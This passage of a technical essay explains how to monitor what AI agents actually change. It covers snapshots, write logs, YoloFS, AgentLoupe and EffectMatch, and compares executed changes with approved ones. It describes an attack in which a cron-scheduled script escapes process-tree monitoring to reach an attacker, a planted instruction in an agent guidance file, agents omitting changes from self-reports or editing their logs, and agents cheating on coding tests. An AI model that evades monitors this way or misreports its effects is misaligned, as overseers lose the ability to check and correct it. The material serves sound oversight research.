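Binding has limits even when every step works. Wu and colleagues state that their method does not establish that a system carries out the approved action faithfully or that the outcome is correct. Kodathala and colleagues add that a person can approve a harmful action even when the display describes it accurately, and that approval gives no protection when the rules let an action run without it.

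The update to invoice 4711 could pass every step, with a matching digest, an invoice that is still pending, a vendor in good standing and a command that runs only once. The trigger was already in the database when someone approved the update, so comparing the state at approval with the state at execution shows no change. When the update runs, the database marks the invoice as paid, and the trigger also inserts the notification, which nobody approved.

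A receipt that lists only the requested change would look complete. Finding the notification requires a record of the notifications table from before the command ran, or a log of every write the command caused.

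## Recording the state before and after an action

A snapshot is a stored record of the state at one moment, such as a copy of the notifications table taken before the update to invoice 4711. A state comparison lists the differences between two snapshots. The alternative is a write log, which records each write as it happens.

Whoever sets up the monitor has to decide what to cover, how often to take snapshots, whether to keep every write, how to link a change to one action, and where to store the record.

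### Which objects to cover

The snapshot taken before an action must include any object the action will change, even though no one yet knows which objects those are. Zhang and colleagues therefore require an observation boundary to be declared in advance. The boundary lists the objects whose changes the monitor can establish and the routes by which a command can reach them. In the invoice example, it includes both tables and the trigger that connects them.

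The public reports showed that recording only the project folder can miss changes to files elsewhere. A snapshot of the whole disk still leaves out a program that the agent left running, or a setting that a service keeps only in memory. E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud machines, takes snapshots that include both files and memory. But *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that even snapshots of a whole machine leave out external state, such as a record on another company's server.

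Recording more of the disk takes more storage and also picks up more irrelevant changes. Programs constantly write caches, logs and temporary files, so a comparison of the whole disk may list hundreds of differences unrelated to the agent's task.

### How often to take a snapshot

The minimum is one snapshot before the agent's first action and one after its last. If a file disappears during a run of 200 commands, comparing these two snapshots doesn't identify the command that deleted it. The comparison also comes too late to stop later commands that relied on the file.

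A snapshot after every command solves this, but the agent has to wait for each one. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a faster way to save and restore an agent's machine, reports waits of 0.84 seconds on CubeSandbox and 1.07 seconds on E2B, two existing systems that save the whole virtual machine. At E2B's speed, snapshots would add more than five minutes to a session of 300 commands. CubeSandbox spent 84% of the time saving the machine's memory. Each step in the tested workload changed only a tiny fraction of the state, so storing only the changes is much faster.

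Skipping the snapshot for commands that only read would require the harness to identify them from their wording, which is unreliable for commands like `sed`.

The last snapshot can also be taken too late or too early. Test environments often delete themselves when a run ends, so Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, saves the whole database before that cleanup. A scheduled job's effects may appear hours after the last snapshot.

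### Net differences and write logs

Suppose a command changes a settings file, runs a program and then restores the file.

| Moment | Contents of `settings.txt` | Write log |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot before the command | `mode=safe` | Empty |
| The command overwrites the file | `mode=fast` | Write 1: `safe` to `fast` |
| The command restores the file | `mode=safe` | Write 2: `fast` to `safe` |
| Snapshot after the command | `mode=safe` | Two writes |

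The two snapshots are identical, so the net difference is empty, although the write log contains two writes. If the approver cares only about lasting changes to this file, the empty difference is the right answer. But a server that read the file between the two writes may still be running in fast mode, and the approver would know to check for this only from the log.

A log of every write gets long. Many text editors save a file by writing a temporary copy and renaming it, so one edit can produce several entries. Comparing the file before and after the edit shows a single change, which is what a reviewer wants to see.

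Zhang and colleagues require the monitor to choose the unit in advance and use it for both the approved and the executed change. Otherwise, an approval that allows no net change to `settings.txt` would conflict with a log of two writes only because the two records count changes differently. The unit also determines how much detail the record holds. For the invoice, EffectMatch counts writes by type and table, which is enough to reveal an extra row in the notifications table. However, the count would still show one update to the invoices table if the command had changed invoice 4712 instead. A more detailed record would include the individual row and its new value.

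Comparing files also requires a reliable test for whether they are the same. A quick test compares their sizes and modification times, but it can miss the change in the example, because `mode=safe` and `mode=fast` have the same size and a program can set the modification time back. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that computes a digest of a file's contents even when the sizes and times match, much like the digest that ties an approval to an action. This is safer but slower, because the program has to read the whole file.

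### Matching database rows

To compare a database before and after an action, Khurdi matches rows by primary key, the column or columns whose values uniquely identify each row. Matching by position would be unreliable because a database can return rows in a different order each time, and one inserted row can shift all the others. Khurdi also excludes columns that change on every run regardless of what the agent does.

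The table applies this method to invoice 4711, with an added `updated_at` column that the database fills in automatically.

| Table and primary key | Column | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoices, 4710 | status | paid | paid | No difference |
| invoices, 4711 | status | pending | paid | Value changed |
| invoices, 4711 | updated_at | 09:00 | 14:32 | Excluded |
| notifications, 88 | whole row | absent | present | Row added |

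Without the exclusion, every legitimate update would also produce an unapproved change to `updated_at`, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

Khurdi tested which columns vary on their own by running replays from identical copies of a simulated business database. The results differed only in columns that record the current time, and even the automatically generated row numbers were identical. In a live database, other users add rows too, so the new notification might get number 88 or 93. A comparison with the approved result should probably ignore that number and check the notification's contents.

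The comparison misses changes to anything it excludes. Excluding every date column would be a mistake, for example, because a change to an invoice's due date can cost money. If rows are matched by key and a command changes a key from 4711 to 9711, the comparison lists one deleted row and one added row instead of one changed row.

Khurdi could save the whole database because it was a small test copy. Copying a large production database before and after every action would usually be impractical. EffectMatch instead reads audit records of the writes, so the amount of work is proportional to how much the command changed.

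### Which action caused a change

Comparing two snapshots doesn't show what caused each change. If a colleague edits one invoice while the agent edits another, the comparison lists both changes. EffectMatch can separate them because its audit records belong to the agent's own database transaction.

Ordinary files have no such transaction. Changes are easy to track when the tool call specifies the file, as it does with an editing tool. *K-Dense BYOK* labels this kind of link between a step and a file "observed". But a shell command like `make package` doesn't specify which files it changes.

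Another approach is to watch the processes that the agent starts. AgentSight, an earlier monitoring tool, links a system event to a model's response if the event comes from the agent's process tree (the agent's program and all the programs it started, directly or indirectly), happens at about the right time and has matching arguments. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeats this method. An attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour, and the agent then exits. An hour later cron, the Linux service for scheduled jobs, runs the script, which connects to the attacker's computer. AgentSight can't link this connection to the model's response because cron is not in the agent's process tree and an hour is too long for a match by time.

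AgentLoupe follows the files instead:

1. It reads each message between the agent and the model just before encryption or just after decryption, and gives a new request a number.
2. Every process that the agent starts for that request inherits the number.
3. When one of these processes writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the number to the file.
4. Any process that later opens or runs the file takes over the number, and so do the network connections it makes.

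When cron runs the script, the connection leads back to the request that produced it. In another test, one session added a malicious instruction to a file that coding agents read for guidance. An agent in a later session followed it, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

Monitoring made three Claude Code tasks 4.5% to 8.0% slower. The evidence for accuracy is much weaker because it comes only from those two attacks. Numbers can spread too far if many unrelated programs open a marked file, or fail to spread where they should. Bao and colleagues limit the first problem by giving each new request a fresh number linked to the old one, but they have not measured how often either error occurs.

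*Agent-Warden* (2026) also follows changes from a process to a file and then to an unrelated process. Its records cover processes, ordinary files and renames but not the model's messages, so they aren't enough to link a change to a particular request.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that reports its own changes can leave some out, by mistake or on purpose. Zhang and colleagues call such reporting self-attestation, and they instead observe changes through a separate interface that the agent doesn't control.

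The stored record needs protection too. In *K-Dense BYOK*, the software rather than the agent adds one line to a log for each tool call and never changes earlier lines. But the log is a text file in the project folder, so an agent with shell access might be able to edit it.

A hash chain makes edits to the log detectable. Each entry includes a digest of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the link to the next one. The chain doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the log, and someone who can rewrite the whole file could hide an edit by recomputing every later digest. To guard against such rewriting, the monitor can store the latest digest elsewhere or sign each entry with a key that the agent can't access.

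### Four ways to record file changes

Before building YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues compared existing ways of keeping earlier versions of files. They looked at Git, the version control system most programmers use, and at ZFS and Btrfs, versioning filesystems that can preserve earlier states of the files they store. They also looked at OverlayFS, an overlay (or union) filesystem, which puts changes in a separate layer on top of the originals.

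| Method | Coverage | Granularity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | Selected files in one project | One version each time someone saves one | Scanning the folder, hashing changed files and storing copies |
| ZFS and Btrfs | Folders chosen in advance or a whole filesystem | One version per snapshot, with every program's changes mixed together | Moving existing files to a different disk format |
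| OverlayFS | Everything under the original folder | One combined set of changes, unless each snapshot gets its own layer | Copying a file to rename it, and slower lookups as layers accumulate |
| YoloFS | Every file the agent's commands can reach | One set of changes per command | Installing a Linux filesystem and copying files when a command first opens them for writing |

Git can lack a record of the most damaging changes. Users often set Git to ignore large files and files that contain passwords, so it has no earlier version of them. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, so an agent can delete the history along with the project's other files.

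Rolling a whole ZFS filesystem back to an earlier snapshot may also remove work the user has done since that snapshot. YoloFS avoids this by staging only the agent's changes.

### How YoloFS records changes

YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the computer's normal filesystem, and leaves the original files unchanged. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and directs the writes to the copy. A map in memory, called the override tree, determines whether the agent finds a copy, an original file or nothing at each path.

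Every change to the map adds a record to a journal. Suppose a folder contains files `x`, `y` and `z`, and a command empties and rewrites `x`, deletes `y`, and renames `x` to `y`. The journal then contains three records:

1. Path `x` now leads to staged copy 1.
2. Path `y` now leads to nothing.
3. Staged copy 1 moves from `x` to `y`.

To let the user review the changes, a program replays these records and compares the result with the original folder. The net change is that `x` is gone and `y` has new contents. Renaming a file changes only the map, so a large file takes no longer to rename than a small one.

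The journal doesn't record every write, because further writes to a staged copy add no records. If one command overwrote `settings.txt` and then restored it, the version with `mode=fast` could be lost. If one command overwrote the file and another restored it, YoloFS would keep both versions, because by default it takes a snapshot after every command.

A snapshot is only a marker in the journal. When a later command opens a file that was staged before the marker, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. Each record also includes what the path pointed to before the change. YoloFS can therefore list one command's changes from the records between two markers, without replaying the whole session. The agent receives this list after each command.

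In YoloFS, an agent that finds a mistake can return to an earlier snapshot, an operation called travel. The program replays the records that led to that snapshot and installs the resulting map. It also adds a travel marker and keeps the abandoned records, so the user can still see what went wrong and the agent can undo the return if it was a mistake. Rolling back to an earlier ZFS snapshot discards the later changes, along with that evidence.

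Only the user can commit the staged changes or discard the session. The agent's commands can't reach the underlying filesystem, where YoloFS keeps the journal and the staged copies. Both survive a crash, and the program then rebuilds the map from the journal.

### Speed and interruptions

Zhong and colleagues compared YoloFS with Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, by reading and writing a 1 GB file. YoloFS's throughput stayed within 2% of Ext4's in all six tests, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. The file was already in staging, so these figures leave out the initial copy that YoloFS makes when a command opens an original file for writing.

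OverlayFS supported only about 50 snapshots and slowed down as they accumulated. With hundreds of snapshots, YoloFS took no longer to create and read files, but it did take longer to commit them. In a more realistic test, which involved repeatedly editing and rebuilding the Linux kernel, YoloFS took about as long as Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS.

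The researchers also tested whether YoloFS interferes with ordinary work. They wrote 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, and counted how often the agent needed the user's permission to continue.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Permission requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
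| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

The difference in success between the two Claude Code rows is about one task. The drop in requests is clearer, and most of it comes from work inside the project. Claude Code alone made 0.8 requests per task there, while Claude Code with YoloFS made none, because the user could still reject every change later. Outside the project, the two were much closer, at 1.1 and 0.9 requests per task.

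These counts exclude the time a user needs to review the staged changes at the end. A program approved every request, so the test measures interruptions rather than how well people judge the requests. Codex matched YoloFS's 0.4 because it requests permission only for commands that can't run in its sandbox.

### What an action receipt should hold

A receipt should record who approved an action and why, since a list of changed files doesn't include that information. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes an open specification for systems that control agents' actions, including the fields every receipt must contain. The table shows these fields with invented details for invoice 4711.

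| Field | Required contents | Invoice 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Tool, operation, parameters and time | Database update, invoice 4711 to paid, 14:32 |
| Context | Session and what had happened in it so far | Session 52, after the agent read the invoice |
| Identity | Person, service account, agent and their permissions | Accounts clerk, billing service, agent 3, may edit invoices |
| Decision | Result, the policy that applied and the reason | Allowed after approval, under the payments policy |
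| Approval | Approver, decision and time, if someone had to approve | Finance manager, approved at 14:30 |
| Deferral | Reason, resolution and time, if the system postponed the action | None |
| Outcome | Result of execution and any error details | Success |
| Signature | A cryptographic signature that others can check offline | Signature over all the fields above |

The specification also requires receipts for actions that the system blocked or postponed. Without them, an investigator couldn't tell whether the system blocked an action or the agent never tried it.

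The outcome field records too little for post-execution monitoring. Errico distinguishes a tool's output, such as a success message, from its effect on the outside system, but the required field holds only the result of execution, so the receipt above omits the notification. The receipt also needs a list of observed changes, the boundary within which the monitor looked for them, and digests of the snapshots or logs that support the list.

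Receipts can also be missing. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) calculates the share of expected receipts that a system has, including those from just before and just after each tool call. Across 96 test cases, the share was 52%. Wang deliberately included agent platforms that supply evidence only afterwards, so the figure partly reflects the choice of platforms. The result is hard to check because Wang has not published the test cases, and Wang works for the company behind the system.

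### Effects that leave no difference

Some effects don't change any object that the snapshots cover. They require another kind of record.

| Effect | Comparison of snapshots | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A script reads an SSH key | The key file is unchanged | A log of file reads |
| The script sends the key to an attacker | No file has to change | A log of network connections |
| An agent sends a message | At most, a copy among the sent messages | A receipt with the recipient and the account used |
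| An agent edits a record on another company's server | Nothing, because the server is outside the boundary | That company's log, or a query before and after |

YoloFS's journal includes the reads that YoloFS asked the user about or blocked. A read that an existing rule allows leaves no entry, so an overly broad permission also leaves more reads unrecorded.

For messages and other external actions, the details of the request matter more than the state of the agent's computer. Wang's receipts include the destination, whether the public can see it, and whether the agent used a company or a personal account. The report file on disk would be identical whether the agent posted the report from the right account or the wrong one.

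The monitor's position determines which of these actions it can record. According to Errico, a gateway between the agent and its tools can record the full request, but not a shell command that contacts a website directly. Monitoring code built into the agent's software covers only the paths that developers connected to it. A monitor in the operating system's kernel covers every connection, but it can't distinguish an email from a database query, and encryption usually hides the contents. It could record that a script read the SSH key and then sent data to an unknown address, but not whether the data included the key.

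## Comparing the executed change with the approved change

Even a perfect record of the update to invoice 4711 doesn't show whether the update was acceptable. A program can check that only if someone has written down the approved change in the same form as the record. EffectMatch compares the two for databases and business applications. Where it can hold a change back, it commits the change only if the change matches the approved one.

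### Two lists of changes

Zhang and colleagues treat each change as a multiset, a collection in which the order of the items doesn't matter but the number of copies does. One notification is therefore different from two identical ones. The approved change *A* contains every lasting change that the approver accepts for one execution. For the invoice, it has one item:

*A* = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid}

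The executed change *E* contains every lasting change that the execution produced within the declared observation boundary. With the trigger in place, it has two items:

*E* = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid, new notification about invoice 4711}

Let *A*(*x*) and *E*(*x*) be the number of copies of item *x* in *A* and *E*. *E* equals *A* if *E*(*x*) = *A*(*x*) for every item. If *E*(*x*) is larger, *E*(*x*) − *A*(*x*) copies are extra. If *A*(*x*) is larger, *A*(*x*) − *E*(*x*) copies are missing. Here, one notification is extra. If the command had marked the invoice as cancelled instead of paid, the change to cancelled would be extra and the change to paid would be missing.

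Because *A* lists what may change, the approver doesn't have to predict what could go wrong. An extra notification is a mismatch even if the approver never thought about notifications. Scoring checklists for agents often lack this advantage. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), they aren't designed to list every way a task can go wrong, so finding unrequested side effects takes a separate pass over the agent's actions.

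For their database tasks, Zhang and colleagues kept the values in each row as well as counts of writes by type and table, because the counts alone would not reveal one wrong name among 200 imported customers.

*E* can also equal *A* because the monitor missed something. EffectMatch therefore has to establish that *E* is complete, which a long log doesn't prove. The records must cover every change the execution made within the boundary, keep the details and counts the comparison needs, and include only changes from this execution.

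### Three verdicts

If *E* is complete, the verdict is exact when *E* equals *A* and diverged when it differs from *A*. If EffectMatch can't establish that *E* is complete, the verdict is indeterminate.

| What happens to invoice 4711 | Is *E* complete? | Difference from *A* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command marks it as paid and changes nothing else | Yes | None | Exact |
| The trigger also adds a notification | Yes | One extra item | Diverged |
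| The command marks it as cancelled | Yes | One extra item and one missing item | Diverged |
| The command marks it as paid, but the write records for the notifications table are lost | Not established | Unknown | Indeterminate |

In the last row, all the records available to EffectMatch match the approval. The trigger may still have added a notification, so the verdict can't be exact.

Under this definition, EffectMatch returns an indeterminate verdict if it finds an unapproved notification but lacks some other record, even though the change clearly doesn't match. This matters little in practice, because dependent work can continue only after an exact verdict.

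Keeping "indeterminate" separate from "diverged" matters most when a reply gets lost. Suppose the agent sends a payment for the invoice and the connection drops. A system that treats the payment as failed may pay twice, and one that treats it as successful may reconcile the accounts against a payment that never happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also allows a check after a tool call to return "unknown", because some services take time to show an update. An overly strict check could report that delay as a failure and trigger a retry.

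*AgentEval* (2026) reports a third verdict, "unknown", for five of 30 completed test runs. Of the rest, 23 passed and two failed. A check of the goal alone passed the same 23 but counted the other seven as failures.

### The procedure in PostgreSQL

Zhang and colleagues developed the procedure most fully for PostgreSQL, an open-source database. An administrator first registers the tables, triggers and functions that EffectMatch should cover. Each registered table then gets an additional trigger that makes the same kind of record for every write, whether the write comes from the agent's command or from one of the application's own triggers.

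EffectMatch then handles each command as follows:

1. It confirms that the approval is still valid for this execution and marks it as used.
2. It reads the database's current configuration through a separate connection that the agent can't use. Each route from the agent's account to a lasting change must be one that EffectMatch either observes or blocks. An unregistered function or a usable link to another database is neither, so EffectMatch refuses to run the command.
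3. It opens a transaction, locks the registered tables and reads their contents.
4. It runs the agent's command inside the transaction.
5. It forces any postponed triggers to run.
6. It collects the write records that belong to this transaction. In the public database tasks, it also reads the tables again and checks that the differences agree with the records.
7. It compares *E* with *A*, and rolls back the transaction if they differ or if *E* is incomplete.
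8. If they match, it reads the configuration again and confirms that the transaction still contains the changes that it checked.
9. It commits the transaction if this final check succeeds and rolls it back otherwise. Either way, it saves the decision for any program that depends on the result.

Without step 5, EffectMatch could miss the notification. PostgreSQL lets a database designer postpone certain checks, and the triggers attached to them, until the transaction commits. If the notification trigger were postponed, EffectMatch would record only the status change and find an exact match, and the commit would then insert the notification. The command `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` prevents this. According to PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* manual page, the switch to immediate checking also applies to changes that the transaction has already made. The triggers therefore run while EffectMatch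 can still record and discard their writes.

The locks keep other users from changing the registered tables during the comparison. Each public database task needed 11 to 13 registered tables, including some that the agent wasn't asked to change. On a busy system, other users might have to wait to change any of them, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how long the waits would be.

A rollback can leave a small gap in the row numbers. PostgreSQL usually doesn't reuse a discarded row's number, so if the rejected notification had number 88, the next one may get 89. Zhang and colleagues treat these gaps separately from changes to the tables' contents.

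### Systems that cannot hold a change

The PostgreSQL procedure works because the database can hold a change until EffectMatch has checked it. Many outside services can't do this, so Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system.

| Kind of system | What EffectMatch controls | What it can do about a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| One that can hold a change, such as a database transaction or a draft awaiting publication | The commit | Discard the change |
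| A service that the agent can reach only through EffectMatch's gateway | The content of each request and the credentials for sending it | Block dependent work, but not undo the change |
| An opaque service, which offers neither kind of control | Only the requests that pass through EffectMatch | Block dependent work, if necessary because the evidence is incomplete |

The gateway builds each request from *A* instead of forwarding the agent's version, so the agent can't add an unapproved field. It also attaches an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request. If the agent pays invoice 4711 and the bank's reply gets lost, EffectMatch records the result as indeterminate and doesn't resend the payment automatically.

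After sending a request, EffectMatch can read the affected record back from the service. Zhang and colleagues tested this with eight operations on GitHub issues, five times each. They changed the issue's title from outside in one set of runs and made the read fail in another. EffectMatch withheld permission to continue in all 40 runs of each set.

Reading back the title, text, status, labels and assignees shows their current values, but not who changed them or what else the request did. Matching fields are therefore weaker evidence than a finding that the whole execution exactly matched the approved change.

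### How the researchers wrote the approvals

The experiments test the comparison fairly only if *A* doesn't come from the execution being checked. For three database tasks and twelve business tasks, Zhang and colleagues wrote the approvals independently, calculating each expected result from the customer's request, the initial data and the business rules, without running the agent's commands.

One request is for a shop to cancel whatever it still can in order ORD-7281. The customer has received a phone, but the shop hasn't shipped the phone case. The approved change cancels the case, sets a refund of 35, returns the money to the original payment methods and marks the order as partly cancelled. Nothing else may change. In a faulty version of the task, the researchers raised the refund to 36. The order still looked properly cancelled, but EffectMatch rejected the result because the amount differed.

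In the database tasks, EffectMatch committed all nine correct runs (three for each task). It rejected all 27 runs with planted triggers, which AgentSpec's rule for visible commands had allowed.

In the business tasks, EffectMatch rejected the 117 wrong results that rollback on error had accepted. It committed all 36 correct runs and 27 runs in which a duplicated write did not change the final result.

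For a broader test on 206 business tasks, the researchers ran each task once without a fault and used the saved result as *A*. They then ran every version of each task three times.

| Version of the task | Measure, out of 618 runs | No check | Rollback on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Correct final state | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| First write omitted | Wrong results saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
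| First write duplicated | Wrong results saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Rollback on error lost 21 correct results because a tool had reported an error along the way, although the later calls recovered from it.

EffectMatch's perfect scores are unsurprising, because the tests count a result as wrong if it differs from *A*, and EffectMatch rejects any result that differs from *A*. If *A* is correct and the program can see all the data, it should score perfectly as long as it works as designed. The results do show that the program worked and that call rules and error signals missed many wrong results. But the larger test provides no evidence that people could write 206 correct approvals, because each one came from a saved run.

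An ordinary test of whether the agent reached its goal would also have missed some of these errors. In four tasks from another public benchmark, ToolSandbox, the researchers added an unrequested reminder to the result. All 12 runs still passed the benchmark's goal checks, while EffectMatch rejected all 12.

### What each part contributes

The researchers also ran an ablation, removing parts of EffectMatch one at a time. The complete program stopped every fault in this table.

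| Part removed | Fault | Result without that part |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of *E* with *A* | The wrong results from the database and business tasks | Committed all 27 and all 117 |
| Complete observation | An extra write that is absent from *E* | Committed it in all 20 runs |
| Check of who supplied *A* | An untrusted source supplies a matching *A* | Accepted it in all 20 runs |
| Single use of an approval | Someone reuses an old approval | Repeated the outside effect in all 20 runs |
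| Link between the verdict and the checked change | A cancelled invoice replaces the paid one after the check | Committed the wrong invoice in all 20 runs |
| Second reading of the configuration | Someone grants a new database permission after the first reading | Committed in all 20 runs |

Removing the saved decision also let dependent work start after a mismatch.

In the untrusted approval case, *E* matched *A* exactly. A monitor that compares the two can't detect that the wrong person wrote *A*, even if it sees every effect.

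The researchers designed each fault to exploit the missing part, so 20 failures out of 20 is the expected result. The ablations show that no other part of the program catches these faults, but not how often the faults occur. Some seem much less likely than a forgotten trigger.

### Live agents and running costs

Most of these experiments replayed fixed commands. To test EffectMatch with live agents, Zhang and colleagues used six of the twelve business tasks and three setups: a DeepSeek model in a minimal agent loop, the same model in a fuller harness called DSH, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. They ran each task in each setup three times with EffectMatch and three times without it, for a total of 108 episodes.

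The agents produced the correct result in all 108 episodes, but with EffectMatch only 51 of 54 results were saved at first. The other three came from the minimal loop's attempts at the same shopping task, in which the customer wanted gift wrapping for only one of two products. Each time, the agent made the right changes in its private copy of the data but never called the tool that starts the final check, so the copy was not saved.

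The researchers then changed the harness to start the check itself when the agent finishes normally. They reran the three failed episodes, and all three succeeded. The paper's main table combines these with the 15 original successes to give 18 out of 18 for that setup, with a footnote about the reruns. The original failures came from the way the harness used EffectMatch, not from the comparison, but the task still fails for the customer if a correct result isn't saved.

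Every agent got every task right in the live test, so EffectMatch had nothing to reject. The test shows that the comparison can accept correct work on six tasks, but it does not show that the comparison catches the mistakes agents make on their own.

EffectMatch added a median of only 1.08 milliseconds of computing time across 18 business tasks, each timed in 30 pairs of runs. The typical task became about 4.3 times slower, but only because the tasks took less than a millisecond without EffectMatch. These times exclude the language model and any delay from remote services.

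In PostgreSQL, checking the routes raised the median time for one operation with five changes from 13.29 to 29.13 milliseconds. Most of the increase came from opening two new connections to read the configuration, one for each check. This delay would be negligible for an agent that waits a second or more for the model's next tool call. Writing approvals and registering systems is probably a larger burden, but the researchers did not measure it.

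### Who should write the approved change

Zhang and colleagues have the application or the task's owner supply *A*. The agent shouldn't write it, because an agent that misunderstands a request would probably put the same mistake in both the approval and the command. If the agent thought the customer wanted to cancel all of order ORD-7281, its *A* would include the phone and match the wrong result.

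Asking an agent to declare its intentions can still be useful, but a match with that declaration is weak evidence. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, found that in 49 runs where agents cheated on coding tests, the types of action they declared contradicted the observed effects of their actions in only 3, partly because the check didn't apply to edits made with file tools.

A rule can generate each approval, so nobody has to write it from scratch. For example, a rule for cancelling orders can select the unshipped items and calculate the refund for any order, and the result becomes *A*. Someone still has to write the rule correctly. The researchers wrote theirs by hand and didn't test whether a language model could derive *A* from a request.

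The researchers also made the work easier by using only requests that left no choices open in the twelve business tasks. In one of the database tasks, the detailed instructions led to nine employees, but the final sentence mentioned ten. The researchers followed the detailed instructions. A company would have to settle such questions before the agent starts, which is inconvenient but may be better than letting the agent guess.

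People also disagree about what a request permits. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes SABench, a benchmark of 201 office tasks whose designers specify which writes each task permits. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint by email. Four of the eleven models tested also added a comment to an internal ticket about the complaint. SABench counts the comment as unauthorised, although some offices would surely welcome it.

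Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 possible writes from these tasks, and 28 of the writes had no clear majority either way. Unauthorised writes occurred in 15.2% of all runs under the benchmark's own rule, but in 7.6% when only writes visible to outsiders counted. *A* is therefore a policy decision as well as a technical description, and an exact verdict only confirms that the execution followed that policy.

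Software could help by describing what a tool normally does. *Contract2Tool* (2026) tries to learn a tool's requirements and effects from observable evidence instead of assuming that someone has written them down. The approver might learn from this that updates to the invoices table usually create notifications, but would still have to decide whether to allow one for invoice 4711.

### Results that may acceptably differ

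Requiring an exact match can reject a correct result. When an agent adds a laptop to a shopping cart, the shop generates an identifier for the new cart item that nobody can know in advance. In the live shopping tasks, Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed new items to have different identifiers and ignored the order of items in the cart. The products, quantities, prices and gift wrapping still had to match. They fixed these rules before the runs so that they couldn't relax them later to excuse a bad result.

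EffectMatch suits tasks with one right answer, such as a cancellation with a fixed refund, far better than tasks in which the agent has to work out the answer, such as coding. The same bug can have many correct fixes, and no approval can list them all. An approval that permits any change to one file does not ensure that the new code works.

A mismatch can also mean that *A* is incomplete. If the company does want a notification whenever someone pays an invoice, EffectMatch will reject the update until the approver adds the notification to *A*. Teams that start using such a check will probably see many of these rejections at first, and each one requires a new approval before the agent can try again. The danger is that people get used to adding whatever the last run produced.

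### What the tests leave out

EffectMatch covers only the objects and routes that someone has registered. The public benchmark contains 21 database tasks, of which Zhang and colleagues implemented three. Of the other 18, ten need further setup or business rules, five require the agent to create functions, triggers or access policies, and three involve physical indexes, permission audits and an extension for vector data. The researchers describe these 18 as unimplemented rather than as failures. They propose to extend coverage by registering more operations and observers, though each extension adds to the work of running the system.

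Even for PostgreSQL, the researchers don't claim to have tested every way a command could cause a change. The integrated test had five scenarios, each repeated 20 times, and all 100 runs ended as expected. The researchers also assume that administrators don't alter functions or outside protections while a command runs. The second reading of the configuration catches some violations of this assumption, but not necessarily all.

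All the wrong results came from faults that the researchers planted. Some were realistic enough, such as an omitted write, while others were artificial, such as raising a refund by one after the tools had finished. The right verdict is known for a planted fault, but planted faults can't show how often agents cause such errors or whether real errors fall within the registered boundary. Zhang and colleagues rely on the planted faults only as evidence of error detection, and on the live episodes as evidence of successful integration.

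### Judging the effects without a written approval

When nobody can write *A* in advance, a language model can judge the observed effects against the user's request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that does this for shell commands. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated environment without network access), runs the command there and summarises what changed. A separate model reads the summary and the request. If it approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason so it can try another way.

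The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and interfered with 1.0% of the safe twins. The same model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it had no summary of effects, and just as many when it had to predict the effects by reading the files the command used.

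Observation therefore helps both a model's judgement and an exact comparison. But 7.8% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm under Caper, and 33.3% did with a weaker model as the judge. The model can also have little evidence to judge from. In one task, a database migration deleted three tables, and the model blocked it because the summary showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 KB, although some legitimate migrations also shrink a database.

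These 102 tasks are also relatively easy to judge once the effects are visible. When the model saw only the command and the summary, without the user's request, 1.0% of the tasks ended in harm and it blocked no safe twins. The notification for invoice 4711 would be harder to judge, because nothing about the new row is suspicious in itself. Whether the notification does harm depends on who receives it and what the company wants them to know.

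## Deciding whether a change is harmful

EffectMatch can show that nobody approved the notification about invoice 4711, but not that the notification harms anyone. An action is harmful if it leaves the user, the company or an outsider worse off. To recognise harm, a program needs information about how the change affects them.

### Mismatch and harm

A change can be harmful or harmless whether or not it matches what was approved, so the invoice could end up in any of four situations.

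| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The change matches the approval | The database marks the invoice as paid, and the company has sent the money | The database marks the invoice as paid, but the company never sent the money |
| The change differs from the approval | The trigger also notifies the accounts clerk, who finds this useful | The trigger also tells the vendor that the company has paid, although it never sent the money |

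EffectMatch would commit both changes in the first row, because the approver made the mistake in the harmful case. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives a similar example. A user asks an agent to email a slide deck to a mailing group, and the agent does exactly that. The group includes an address outside the company, so the deck reaches someone who shouldn't have it.

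A mismatch between the actual change and the approved one is usually enough reason to hold back a change that the system hasn't committed yet, since a short delay does little harm. Whether the change is harmful matters more once it is permanent, because reversing it can cause new problems. Harm also matters when nobody could write the approved change in advance, as in most coding work, because there is then nothing to compare the actual change with.

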